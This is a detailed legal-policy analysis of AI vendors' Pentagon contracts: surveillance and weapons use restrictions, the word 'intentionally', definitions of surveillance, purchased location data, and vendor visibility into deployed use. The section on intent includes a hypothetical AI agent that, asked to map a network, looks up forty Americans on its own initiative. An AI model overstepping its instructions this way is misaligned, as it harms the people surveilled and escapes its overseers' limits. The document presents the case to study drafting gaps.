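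OpenAI's head of national security partnerships has said that the company intended "all lawful" uses to mean uses that were lawful when the contract was signed. Astral Codex Ten, written by non-lawyers who consulted an expert in national security law, calls that reading highly non-standard. Mowshowitz found that almost every legal opinion he had seen rejected it, though he could see a case for applying it to the dated directive. In a dispute, OpenAI's intention would carry little legal weight unless the department had shared it or at least known of it. Emails from the negotiations might show that it did, and an unpublished clause defining "applicable law" by date would establish OpenAI's reading. But OpenAI introduced its excerpt as "the relevant language", and it would be odd to leave out such a clause.

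Tying a contract to the law as of a fixed date would also help only if the rules later loosened, because the department would have to obey any tighter rules Congress passed anyway. That could be valuable for surveillance, where a future administration might relax an executive order. For weapons, it would only preserve the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the department can reinterpret without changing a word.

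The March additions come closer to listing specific prohibited acts. They extend the surveillance ban to "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The February wording covered only "private information" and so arguably allowed this. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army whose comments Mowshowitz reprinted, thought the extension went beyond current law and welcomed it. Its scope depends on how "intentionally" is interpreted and what counts as surveillance.

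Carson also noticed that the sentence about commercial data records what "the Department understands" the ban to prohibit, not simply what the ban prohibits. Playing an "evil" government lawyer, he suggested that the department could exploit the difference. The worry is fair, but the risk is probably small. The sentence explains a "shall not", it opens with "For the avoidance of doubt", and the department would look bad in court disowning a reading it had put in writing. The phrase "Consistent with applicable laws" at the start of the ban is more troubling, because the department could argue that it limits the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. OpenAI's best answer is that the contract specifically mentions commercial data, which agencies may generally buy.

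### "Should not" and the veto disclaimer in Google's contract

If the leaked text is accurate, Google's contract covers the same two subjects in much weaker words. The system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI says this wording means such uses would be unwelcome but not a breach of the contract.

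Federal drafting habits support him. "Not intended for" describes the product and doesn't bind its user. The FAR has long defined "shall" as an imperative, and "should" as an expected course of action that officials follow unless it is inappropriate. Those definitions may not govern Google's agreement directly, but the people who write federal contracts know the difference between the two words, and a judge would assume that they did.

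The qualifier at the end, "without appropriate human oversight and control," weakens the sentence further. Most readers will apply it to autonomous weapons, but the department could grammatically apply it to surveillance too, and the sentence would then not cover mass surveillance of Americans with appropriate oversight. Google's public position does not resolve the ambiguity, because the spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* put the phrase in the same place. "Appropriate" is also as open to interpretation here as it is in Directive 3000.09. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told The Information that appropriate oversight of weapons need not mean a person has to act between the identification of a target and the order to fire.

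The disclaimer that follows gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. If a contract combined this disclaimer with a firm ban, such as "The Government shall not use the AI System for domestic mass surveillance," the department could argue that running a lawful surveillance program is an operational decision, and that a vendor that sues or cuts off service to stop the program is attempting a veto. The vendor would answer that the government accepted the limit when it signed, and that enforcing an agreed limit does not control the government's decisions. Anthropic drew much the same line when it wrote that its exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". The vendor would have a fair chance, because courts try to read contracts so that every term has some effect. A vendor with a firm ban could probably accept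 such a disclaimer if another sentence made clear that enforcing the ban is not a veto.

Google has no firm ban to enforce, because the department promised nothing in the "should not" sentence, and the disclaimer removes any remaining chance of reading a right into it. Google can still object to unlawful uses, as any vendor with an "any lawful use" clause can. It also reportedly promised to adjust its safety filters on request, which gives up the technical fallback that OpenAI says it kept. The leaked wording supports the view of Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who called the result "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

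The Pentagon had agreed to "shall not" wording with OpenAI about eight weeks earlier, and OpenAI says it had asked the department to make the same terms available to every AI company. So either Google did not press for them, or the department would not repeat them, or the leak left something out. In her July letter, Warren asks whether the terms are identical for all eight vendors, and whether the department offered any of them language it had not offered Anthropic.

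## What does the word "intentionally" do to a prohibition?

The ban that OpenAI added to its Pentagon contract in March 2026 has the firm "shall not" that Google's lacks, but it covers only what the department does "intentionally". The sentence explaining the ban repeats this limit with the phrase "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring". "Intentionally" and "deliberate" are intent qualifiers, which limit a ban to acts done with a certain state of mind.

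Adding "intentionally" to a prohibition means the vendor has to prove what somebody had in mind as well as what happened. Contract law doesn't otherwise require proof of intent. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that judges often follow, describes contract liability as strict, meaning that a party who breaks a promise owes damages "even if he is without fault". A warehouse that promises to keep vaccines cold breaks its contract when the freezer fails, however careful its staff were.

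### Whose intent, and intent to do what?

The clause states that the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance but doesn't identify the user, who could be the analyst who types the prompt, the commander who set the task or the office that bought the data. Courts usually attribute to an organization the intent that an employee forms on the job, so one commander's intent to watch Americans would probably make the use intentional, even if the analyst didn't know about it.

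Intent is harder to prove when the relevant facts are spread among several people. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a fraud case against a contractor, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to let the government prove guilty knowledge by adding up innocent facts known to different employees. The Pentagon could use the same reasoning in its own defense. If the purchasing office knows that a dataset includes Americans, and the analyst knows what the model is doing with it, neither may have intended the combination.

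AI agents make this worse. Suppose an analyst tells an agent to "map this network", and the agent looks up forty Americans who called someone in it, without being told to. Anthropic had warned the Pentagon about roughly this. Under OpenAI's wording it appears not to be a breach, because no person chose those lookups. Courts have little precedent for such cases. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court judged what a company knew when its trading program made trades at absurd prices by looking at the programmer's state of mind. That works for a program that follows fixed rules, but for a large language model it would lead the court to the vendor's engineers, who know nothing about the task. A contract can avoid the problem by treating every step the agent takes as an act of the person who gave the instruction.

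The word "intentionally" also raises the question of what the person has to intend. An analyst nearly always intends to run the query, but the department would argue that the analyst must also have intended the people in the results to be Americans. This argument has some grammatical support from *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), in which the Supreme Court read "knowingly" in an identity theft statute as applying to the rest of the phrase that followed.

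The vendor's best reply is that "intentionally" has a broader meaning in tort law, the law of civil wrongs. The Restatement (Second) of Torts treats a result as intended if the person wanted it or believed it was "substantially certain" to follow. Intelligence lawyers use the word more narrowly. The Pentagon's 2016 manual on intelligence activities, DoD Manual 5240.01, treats the collection of Americans' information as incidental if nobody deliberately sought it, "regardless of whether it is expected or reasonably anticipated to occur". The manual governs the department's intelligence components, and OpenAI says the Pentagon's intelligence agencies can't use its services without a new agreement. Even so, a department lawyer who saw "deliberate" in the contract would naturally read it this way.

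This is the critics' main complaint. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects that the government has for years described its mass surveillance of Americans as merely incidental. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, a former Pentagon official who worked on military AI called the qualifier a "get out of jail free card." The article also describes a March 2013 Senate hearing at which Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, and then, when pressed, "Not wittingly." Documents that Edward Snowden leaked a few months later showed that the agency routinely collected such data.

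### The ladder of mental states

American law has several standards between wanting a result and merely causing it, and a drafter could put any of them in a use restriction. Under any of them, the vendor would have to prove the breach, mostly from records the government holds.

- **Purpose.** The Model Penal Code, a template for many state criminal codes, says people act purposely when a result is their "conscious object". To meet this standard, a vendor would need orders, emails or prompts that show someone wanted to watch Americans.
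- **Knowledge.** US export rules restrict some sales if the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden end use. The Export Administration Regulations define the term to include "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", which a court or agency may infer from "willful avoidance of facts". Motive is irrelevant. The vendor needs evidence of what the department had been told, such as a data broker's description of its product.
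- **Reckless disregard.** The False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government, covers people who act in "reckless disregard of the truth or falsity" of a claim, and requires no proof of specific intent to defraud. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court described such people as aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the claim is false. For a use restriction, the evidence would be a warning and the lack of any reasonable precaution.
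- **Strict terms.** These ask only what the user did. OpenAI's February ban on domestic law enforcement is one example, since it has no intent word. The vendor needs a record of what the system did and to whose data.

A drafter can also base a prohibition on how likely a result is instead of what the user intends. For example, one provision of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the president authorize certain surveillance without a court order only if the Attorney General certifies under oath that there is "no substantial likelihood" of acquiring Americans' communications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). An outsider with the data could check a likelihood, but not a purpose.

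AI may provide somewhat better evidence of purpose than older tools. Analysts write to a model in ordinary language, so a prompt can record why they wanted something, which a database search doesn't. But a prompt about "couriers" doesn't show whether the analyst intended to look for Americans. It is also unknown whether the Pentagon has to record the reasons for a task, because the copy of OpenAI's amendment that The Intercept obtained has no readable oversight section.

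The department might also invoke the presumption that officials act in good faith. In *Am-Pro Protective Agency v. United States* (2002), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for government contract cases, held that a contractor can overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence. The presumption concerns bad faith toward the contractor, so it fits a surveillance dispute poorly, but the department would probably still raise it against a vendor that accused officials of deliberately spying on Americans.

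### How "intentionally" worked in Section 702

US surveillance law has used almost the same qualifier since 2008. Section 702 of FISA let agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without an individual court order for each target. Agencies could not "intentionally target" anyone known to be in the United States, or a U.S. person anywhere. But if a target in Karachi exchanges emails with a cousin in Chicago, the agency gets the cousin's messages too. This incidental collection complies with the statute. Agencies may then search what they have collected using the cousin's name, if the search meets separate rules.

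The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, estimates that there were 349,823 foreign targets in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024. Its tables don't give the number of Americans whose communications the agencies collected along with those of the targets. The report does count the terms used to search for information about Americans. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center used or approved 7,724 such terms in 2025, and the FBI used 7,413, though one person may account for several terms.

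The FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, according to the government's fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. The ban on intentional targeting did not change in those years, but the rules for FBI searches did. FBI staff now have to opt in to Section 702 data instead of searching it by default, and they must write a justification and get a supervisor's or attorney's approval before searching for an American. The Justice Department has to audit every such search within 180 days. Congress wrote these rules into law in April 2024, although the FBI had adopted some of them earlier. ODNI credits the technical and policy controls, along with more caution among staff, for much of the decline.

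Under these rules, whoever runs a search must intend to retrieve foreign intelligence, have a specific factual basis for expecting to find it, and design the search to avoid retrieving other material. For searches about Americans, the FBI records its justification in writing before anyone sees the results, so an auditor can compare the stated purpose with the facts. OpenAI's published wording includes a purpose test but doesn't require such a record.

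Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but existing court orders remain in force until they expire, which the Brennan Center says will be on March 17, 2027 (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). In November, Baratta reported on a push to revive the program through the annual defense bill (*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026). EFF and more than 25 other groups oppose this and want agencies to get a court order before searching Americans' communications. An intent test for collection does not limit those searches.

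### A purchased dataset, at each rung

Section 702 covers communications that companies must hand over. Purchased data raises the same problem and is subject to fewer rules. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, cites US Special Operations Command's purchase of location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1 percent of those users were Americans, the military would have bought location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without "intentionally" tracking them.

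Suppose, with invented figures, that a military command makes a similar purchase of a year of location records for 20 million phones in a foreign region. According to the broker's documentation, about 1.5 percent of the phones, or 300,000, belong to Americans, such as aid workers, students and people visiting family. An analyst asks an AI system to find phones that move like those of weapons couriers and to profile each owner. The system flags 5,000 phones. If Americans are as likely to be flagged as anyone else, about 75 of the profiles will be of Americans. The chance that none will be is 0.985 to the power of 5,000, or about 1 in 10^33.

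Under a purpose standard, the command hasn't broken the ban, because it was looking for couriers. OpenAI's assurances wouldn't change that. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* quotes Boaz Barak, who works on safety at the company, as saying the agreement does not permit analysis of "bulk data on Americans" bought from brokers, but the command would say that it bought bulk data on a foreign region. The breach starts if the analyst opens one of the 75 profiles, sees a home address in Ohio and asks the system to follow that phone for another month, because that tracking is deliberate.

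Under a knowledge standard, the result depends on how the clause is drafted. The command knew that the dataset contained Americans and could be practically certain that the system would profile some of them. But the chance that any particular phone belonged to an American was 1.5 percent, far below a "high probability". The command would therefore violate a clause against running the system on data "known to include U.S. persons", but not a clause against profiling "a person known to be a U.S. person". The same distinction probably defeats the vendor's argument from tort law. The later Restatement (Third) of Torts suggests limiting "substantial certainty" to cases where the victim is a particular person or one of a small, localized group, and a group of 300,000 phone owners is too large to qualify.

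Recklessness depends on what precautions the command takes. Suppose it first removes phones that have American numbers or spend most nights in the United States, and this filters out nine in ten of the Americans. About 30,000 Americans remain, and the system would profile about eight of them. It would be hard to call that reckless. If the command had the broker's documentation on file and filtered nothing, a vendor would have a strong case for recklessness.

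A system violates a strict ban whether it profiles 75 Americans or eight. To detect a violation, the vendor needs only the system's logs and a way to tell which phones belong to Americans. The second is difficult because location records identify devices, not citizenship. Intelligence agencies have the same difficulty when they search Section 702 data, and their procedures set presumptions for people whose status is unknown. The FBI is stricter when it counts batch searches. If one search in a batch of fifty concerns an American, the FBI counts all fifty as searches about Americans. A contract could similarly presume, for example, that any phone that spent thirty nights in the United States belongs to an American.

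### Would a duty to stop and delete do the same job?

The eight stray profiles are the best argument for an intent qualifier. The command took reasonable care, but a strict ban would still put it in breach and perhaps give the vendor grounds to cut off service during an operation. A government can reasonably refuse to promise that an AI system will never process an American's data by accident, because no official could honestly make that promise.

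At least some agencies would probably sign a ban without a qualifier like "intentionally." The Pentagon accepted such bans in February, although those bans mostly restated the law. Agencies using Section 702 also work under rules that treat accidental breaches as violations, and ODNI says they report every identified incident to the surveillance court, whatever the cause. Intent still affects the punishment, since the 2024 law requires "zero tolerance" for willful misconduct by FBI staff and escalating consequences for unintentional violations.

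A use restriction could work the same way. It would ban the use outright but bar the vendor from terminating the contract if the department finds an accidental violation, stops it, deletes the results and tells the vendor. In the example, the command would delete the eight Americans' profiles and keep working. This protects users from liability for accidents about as well as "intentionally" does, and it also helps the people profiled. Agencies already know how to do this, since the remedies for Section 702 violations include deleting improperly collected information and recalling reports already sent out.

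A duty that begins on discovery gives the department a reason not to look, so the contract would also have to require checks, such as a review of a random sample of profiles. The protection should cover only violations that occur despite reasonable precautions. Otherwise the command could skip the filter, profile 75 Americans, read the results and then delete them. Deletion can also conflict with federal rules on keeping records and could destroy evidence of the breach, so the department would need to keep a log of what happened without keeping the profiles. It would probably also want an exception for threats to life, as the FBI has for searches that look only for evidence of a crime.

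Even with those additions, the department gives up more than under OpenAI's wording, because it has to look for its own mistakes and admit them to a vendor. A department that worries only about accidents should be able to accept that, but one that expects to process Americans' data regularly, as a by-product of work aimed at foreigners, would have good reason to insist on "intentionally".

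## How does the definition of surveillance decide what a ban covers?

Even without the word "intentionally", a surveillance ban's scope depends on how "surveillance" is defined. Most people would say that an agency searching records of where Americans go is surveilling them, but American intelligence law mostly uses the word for obtaining information. A department can therefore let analysts ask an AI model about data it already holds and still comply with the ban as its own lawyers read it.

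Suppose, with invented figures, that the security office of an Army base in Oklahoma has bought a month of location records for 400,000 phones around Tulsa and a list of travel bookings from data brokers. An analyst asks an AI system who visited a certain mosque that month and then booked a trip to New York. The system finds the phones that were inside the building, works out whose they are, checks the owners against the bookings and returns fourteen names. Nobody follows these people afterwards. Brad Carson, the former Army general counsel, used nearly the same question to show what OpenAI's March wording might allow.

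### What each word lets out

AI companies usually describe the forbidden use as some version of "domestic mass surveillance of U.S. persons". The Army office could use any word in that phrase to argue that the ban doesn't cover its work.

"Domestic" can describe where the people under surveillance are, but in national security law it often describes where the threat comes from. In *United States v. U.S. District Court* (1972), the Supreme Court required warrants for surveillance of domestic groups and left open the rule for foreign powers and their agents. If the Army office is looking for links to a foreign terrorist group, it can call the query foreign intelligence rather than domestic surveillance, even though everyone on the list lives in Tulsa. If "domestic" refers to geography, the ban covers surveillance of people in Tulsa but not of Americans abroad.

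"Mass" has no legal threshold, so in judging whether surveillance is "mass", the department will count the fourteen names and the vendor will count the 400,000 phones. According to Astral Codex Ten, the government uses "mass domestic surveillance" to mean searching its databases en masse, which it says it does not do, and uses milder terms for building them. Under that usage, a narrow search of an enormous database is not mass surveillance.

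"U.S. persons" covers citizens, permanent residents, companies incorporated in the United States, and associations with a substantial number of members who are citizens or permanent residents. If five of the fourteen are students or engineers on visas, the ban does not protect them, although the Fourth Amendment probably does. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court tied that protection to a person's connection with the country, which someone can have without a green card. OpenAI's March wording adds "nationals", which mainly brings in people born in American Samoa. The definition can also help the vendor, because a mosque incorporated in Oklahoma is itself a U.S. person, and the vendor could argue that the Army surveilled the mosque, whatever its visitors' status.

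In a ban on "surveillance of Americans", intelligence lawyers tend to read "of" as referring to the target. On that reading, the ban doesn't cover Americans whose records are collected along with a foreigner's. The word "intentionally" has much the same effect.

### What the law counts as surveillance

A department lawyer who wanted a narrow meaning for "surveillance" would start with FISA's four-part definition of "electronic surveillance". Three parts concern the contents of wire or radio communications, such as phone calls. The fourth covers using a surveillance device inside the United States to acquire other information, where a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy and the police would need a warrant. The usual example is a hidden camera in a house.

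A visit to a mosque is not a communication, so only the fourth part of the definition could cover the query. The department would answer that it used no surveillance device, because an app on each phone recorded the location and the Army only bought a file. The vendor would have to argue that the AI model is itself the device, an argument with little precedent.

President Reagan's 1981 Executive Order 12333, which governs most intelligence work outside FISA, also defines electronic surveillance narrowly, as acquiring a nonpublic communication by electronic means without the consent of a party to it. The order limits what intelligence agencies may collect about U.S. persons, but it lets them collect publicly available information under procedures that the Attorney General approves.

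The Defense Department's intelligence rules come closer to regulating the query, and their key term is "collection". Until 2016, the department considered information collected only when an employee had received it for use in official duties and had done something to show an intent to use or keep it, so the department could store a great deal without having "collected" it. The Intercept (2014) published a handbook that explained this definition to staff and warned them against relying on the ordinary meaning of the word. DoD Manual 5240.01 replaced the definition in 2016. Information is now collected when an intelligence component receives it, whether or not anyone looks at it. A fact sheet from the Department of Defense (2016) called the new definition one of the manual's key changes. Astral Codex Ten describes the old rule when it says the government still reserves "collecting" for querying.

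The change protects privacy better at the point of purchase but does not protect it during analysis. An analyst's search might have counted as collection under the old definition, but under the new one collection is over before the search begins. If one component passes its files to another, the second has not collected them, because the manual's definition excludes information that other intelligence components disseminate.

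The manual also includes publicly available information among the kinds of information about U.S. persons that components may deliberately collect. It defines the term to include information "available to the public by subscription or purchase". Many brokers sell their files to anyone who can pay, so a component can plausibly call the Tulsa records publicly available.

The manual requires intelligence staff to tailor their searches to the mission, and components must have written procedures for documenting why someone searched raw data for information about U.S. persons. But the manual does not classify searches as surveillance, so a contract that bans only surveillance does not include these rules. The rules also apply only to intelligence components, and a base security office is usually not one. A 1980 directive, 5200.27, has long restricted what the rest of the department may gather or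 process about outsiders, but a security office would rely on its exception for protecting the department's people and property.

Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that the use of language models erodes the rules meant to protect Americans' civil liberties. Rules about acquiring data are especially vulnerable because a model's contribution comes after the data has been acquired.

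### The market for data and the geofence ruling

The gap matters more because agencies can buy so much data to analyze. Brokers sell police and intelligence agencies location, communications, biometric and license plate data, according to *Legal Loopholes and Data for Dollars* (2023), a report in the record of a House Judiciary Committee hearing. Several agencies have spent tens of millions of dollars on multiyear contracts, and their purchasing documents often call the data "open source" or "publicly available". *The Clocks Are Striking Thirteen*, a Texas Law Review article, describes how US Customs and Border Protection bought phone location data to detect undocumented immigrants on the move. My Privacy Blog reported that the FBI's director told Congress the bureau buys commercially available information, which has produced "some valuable intelligence".

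The Pentagon's talks with Anthropic ended, Transformer reported, after the company asked for a binding promise to keep its technology away from such data.

Agencies can buy records they could not demand because of a gap in a statute and the way government lawyers read a Supreme Court decision. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 stops phone and internet companies from handing many customer records to the government without legal process, but it does not address data brokers, which barely existed at the time. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the result as a kind of laundering, in which a company sells records to a broker and the broker sells them to the government. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that under the Fourth Amendment the police generally need a warrant for a week of a suspect's phone location records. Government lawyers read *Carpenter*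 as covering only records that the government compels a company to hand over.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court extended that protection in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police looking for a bank robber had used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones near a place at a given time. The Court held, six to three, that obtaining this location data was a search, even though the data covered only a couple of hours and came from Google. Until then, the government could argue that a short look at someone's movements was not a search. It had also relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they share with a company. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* traces that doctrine to two cases from the 1970s, including *United States v. Miller* (1976), on bank records.

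*Chatrie* did not decide whether an agency may buy data that it would need a warrant to demand. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, think the reasoning points against such purchases, since paying a company for the data should not cancel the customer's expectation of privacy. They do not expect courts to settle the question soon, partly because agencies buy in secret and few people learn of a purchase they could challenge. They also expect agencies to keep trying other arguments, such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement's (ICE) claim that buying location data raises no constitutional problem if the records carry advertising IDs instead of phone numbers.

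If the Army forced a phone company to disclose who had been in the mosque, that would be a search. The airline bookings in the same query look more like the bank records in *Miller*, because travelers give airlines those details to use. Buying either file remains lawful unless a court or Congress prohibits it. Title II of Senate Bill 4082 would limit purchases of data that the police would otherwise need a warrant to get. *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning* (Lopez, 2026) listed it as pending in August. The proposal descends from the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which *End-Running Warrants*, a Yale Law & Policy Review article, describes as a ban on obtaining sensitive data "in exchange for anything of value".

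If a court applied *Chatrie* to purchases, or Congress passed the bill, fewer uses would be lawful, so an "any lawful use" clause would permit the department to do less. Until then, a vendor that has accepted such a clause has in effect agreed that the department may use its model to search the Tulsa file.

### From "private information" to "commercially acquired" information

OpenAI's first wording banned "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", and its weakness was the word "private". The department's manual treats purchasable information as publicly available, so the department could say that the Tulsa file was not private. Axios noted that this wording left location, browsing and financial data from brokers "up for grabs". When someone asked Boaz Barak of OpenAI which words in the agreement ruled out such data, he answered that the company and the department both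 interpreted the agreement as ruling it out.

After *Chatrie*, a vendor could argue that a record of someone's movements is private even when a broker sells it. That argument was much weaker in February, and even if it had succeeded, the word "unconstrained" would still have been a problem, because the mosque query is limited to one building and one month.

The March addition bans "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" and expressly covers "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", which removes the argument about "private" data. Because it mentions "use" as well as "procurement", it applies even to a file that another office bought years ago. It also drops "unconstrained" and has no equivalent of "mass", so following a single American can break it. OpenAI won these substantial gains within three days of announcing the deal.

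The words about commercial data extend the means the sentence covers, but it still applies only if the department is tracking, surveilling or monitoring somebody. Carson raised two objections. The weaker one seems to be the first, that "surveillance" might carry its FISA meaning, which does not include analysis of purchased records. The parties wrote that purchased data can be involved. A definition that excludes purchased data would make those words nearly pointless, and courts try to avoid such readings.

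His second objection is harder to answer. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest watching over time, and the mosque query is a single question. The Pentagon's old intelligence regulation supports his reading, since it defined physical surveillance as observation of a person on a continuing basis. The vendor could reply that the records cover a month, so one question reconstructs a month of movements. *Chatrie* helps the vendor a little, because the Court wrote that a look back through stored location records enables "tireless and absolute surveillance", and a judge might accept the argument. But a vendor that cuts off the Army and then loses in court could owe heavy damages, so the clause gives the vendor little power if it would win only half the time.

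"Personal or identifiable information" has no published definition either. The broker's file lists advertising IDs, not names, and ICE's argument about those IDs could easily be applied here. The IDs ought to count as identifiable because the AI system can match them to names in seconds, but the contract should state this explicitly.

The March sentence also singles out bought data, but agencies hold much data that they didn't buy, such as visa files and tax records. The word "including" should mean that the sentence covers other sources too. A vendor would not want to rely on statute to cover them, though. Bloch-Wehba (2026) argues in *To Unmake the Surveillance State, Rethink the Privacy Act* that the Privacy Act of 1974, the main law on records that federal agencies keep about individuals, urgently needs wider coverage and independent oversight.

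### Definitions that avoid the word

A drafter can instead leave out the word "surveillance" and describe what the user may not do with the system. There are at least four ways to do this.

| The ban turns on | Sample wording | Does it cover the mosque query? | A way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of data | No use on location, travel, financial, browsing or communications records of people in the United States | Yes, for both files | Filter the records with other software and give the model only the names |
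| Operation | No identifying people from records without names, linking separate records about a person, scoring people, or inferring religion, politics or health | Yes. The system identifies and links, and the list itself suggests religion | Do one of the steps outside the system |
| Number of people | No search of records about more than 1,000 people | Yes, if the clause counts phones searched. No, if it counts names returned | Split the search into small ones |
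| Legal process | No search of such records without a court order | Yes, because the Army had no order | Get one very broad order |

The federal government already has a ban defined by the type of data and the number of people or devices it covers. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts sales of Americans' bulk sensitive data to China, Russia and several other countries. For precise location data, "bulk" starts above 1,000 US devices, and for health or financial records it starts above 10,000 people. The rule adds up transfers over twelve months, so a seller can't avoid the limit by splitting a sale into smaller ones, and it applies even if the seller has anonymized the data. The Tulsa file is 400 times over the limit. The rule regulates sales abroad and not the Army's searches, but a department would have difficulty arguing that those thresholds are unworkable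 in an AI contract.

*Chatrie* shows why a clause should count everyone whose data is searched. Google searched more than 500 million accounts to find 19 phones near the robbery, and the police narrowed those to nine and then three. A limit based on the number of people in the final result would have counted only three.

The same case is a good model for defining a ban by operation, because the warrant separated the steps. Google first supplied locations without names, then more movements for a smaller group, and names only at the end. Each step is a distinct act that a system can log, so a contract could allow the first and require permission for the last. Drafters can also describe what AI adds to old data as operations. Assembling scattered records, which worries Amodei, is linking. Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) reports that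 experts have long warned about it. Giving each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score, an example from Astral Codex Ten, is scoring.

A definition of surveillance that lists data types goes out of date. Amodei has suggested that recording all public conversations would probably be constitutional, and that AI could use the recordings to infer people's loyalties. A list limited to what data brokers sell today would miss those recordings. A definition based on operations, such as linking records about people, covers too much, because payroll software does that too. A ban works better when it combines the two, covering identification, linking, scoring and inference only when they use sensitive records.

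Requiring legal process answers much of the Pentagon's complaint about vendors holding a veto, because a judge, not the company, decides whether a search goes ahead. But it is not a complete safeguard, because judges can approve very broad searches. Lopez notes that Google objected to 3,000 judge-signed geofence warrants as too broad, and that the police did not follow up on 2,500 of them. The secret court that oversees FISA once approved orders for the phone records of nearly everyone in the country, on the theory that the whole database was "relevant" to terrorism investigations. A clause that relies on court orders should therefore require an order that names the person, or at least a specific place and time.

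### The legitimate work these definitions catch

The department's best objection is that finding spies and attackers also requires identifying or linking people from sensitive records. A counterintelligence officer may want to compare an engineer's trips with the movements of a foreign handler, and a base commander may want to know which phones have circled the fence at night. An embassy may need the same operations to locate Americans' phones during a coup.

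The first two cases are manageable. The engineer is one person, well under any sensible numerical limit, and employees with security clearances have usually signed releases for their financial and travel records. Nearly all the Americans caught in a coup would consent, and a ban limited to people in the United States would not cover them anyway.

Force protection, the military's term for keeping its own people and bases safe, is a harder case. The commander doesn't know whom to name, so he or she can't get a court order for a named person, and going through the FBI takes time. An exception for force protection would solve this, but it would also allow the mosque query, because a base security office would call that force protection too. A similar problem arose with TALON, a database the Pentagon set up in 2003 for reports of possible threats to its bases. By 2005 it held reports on peaceful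 antiwar gatherings, including a meeting at a Quaker meeting house in Florida, and the Pentagon closed it in 2007.

A narrower exception would require a documented threat against a particular place, limit the search to phones near that place for a few days, and make staff delete the records of everyone they rule out. The commander could check the phones around the fence. The exception would not cover the mosque query unless somebody had evidence of a threat at the mosque. It would also exclude some useful searches, such as a speculative one that would have turned up a real plot, and the department can fairly count that as a drawback.

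Vague wording also causes problems for the department. An officer working under a ban on "mass surveillance" can't tell whether the embassy search is allowed, and the vendor's filters can't reliably classify it either, so they may block it when it is urgently needed. Precise definitions let both sides settle such cases before signing, but they miss uses that nobody foresaw. A vendor would therefore be wise to keep the general ban and add the specific acts as things it "includes".

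## How could a vendor learn that its AI had been used in a forbidden way?

A precise ban does little for a vendor that never learns of violations. Anthropic was close to that position at the Pentagon. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the Northern District of California's August ruling on the supply chain designation, called its limits on use there "purely contractual". The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes block it. Claude Gov had only a monitor that could not block anything and whose risk scores Anthropic could not read.

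Secrecy rules don't fully explain this. The Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, so the company could have had cleared employees read the scores if it had been given access to them.

Anthropic could therefore learn about a use only if someone chose to mention it. In March, The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used the company's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. According to The Intercept, Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

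A vendor can also ask, but Anthropic's experience suggests that asking is risky. One of its executives questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a company that supplies software to the Pentagon. Emil Michael then cited the question in his memo as one reason that Anthropic had become a greater risk. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law or something else, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The district court saw no sign of sabotage in the question. The appeals court took what seems to be the same episode more seriously, because it left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. A contract that gave the vendor a right to ask, and named the official who has to answer, would make such questions routine.

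### What the vendor can see in each type of deployment

How much a vendor can observe depends mostly on who runs the computers.

| Where the model runs | What the vendor can usually see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own cloud | Prompts, answers, accounts and filter alerts, unless the contract limits access | What the customer does with the answers |
| Another company's cloud | Payments and perhaps usage totals | Prompts and answers, unless the host shares them |
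| A classified network | Whatever its cleared staff may look at, which can be nothing | Everything, if the customer or a partner runs the system |
| The customer's own machines | Nothing after delivery | Everything, including changes to the model |

A vendor that runs its own cloud can't always read what passes through it. Large customers often negotiate for the vendor not to keep their prompts, and GSA's clause lets the vendor access government data only as needed to perform the contract.

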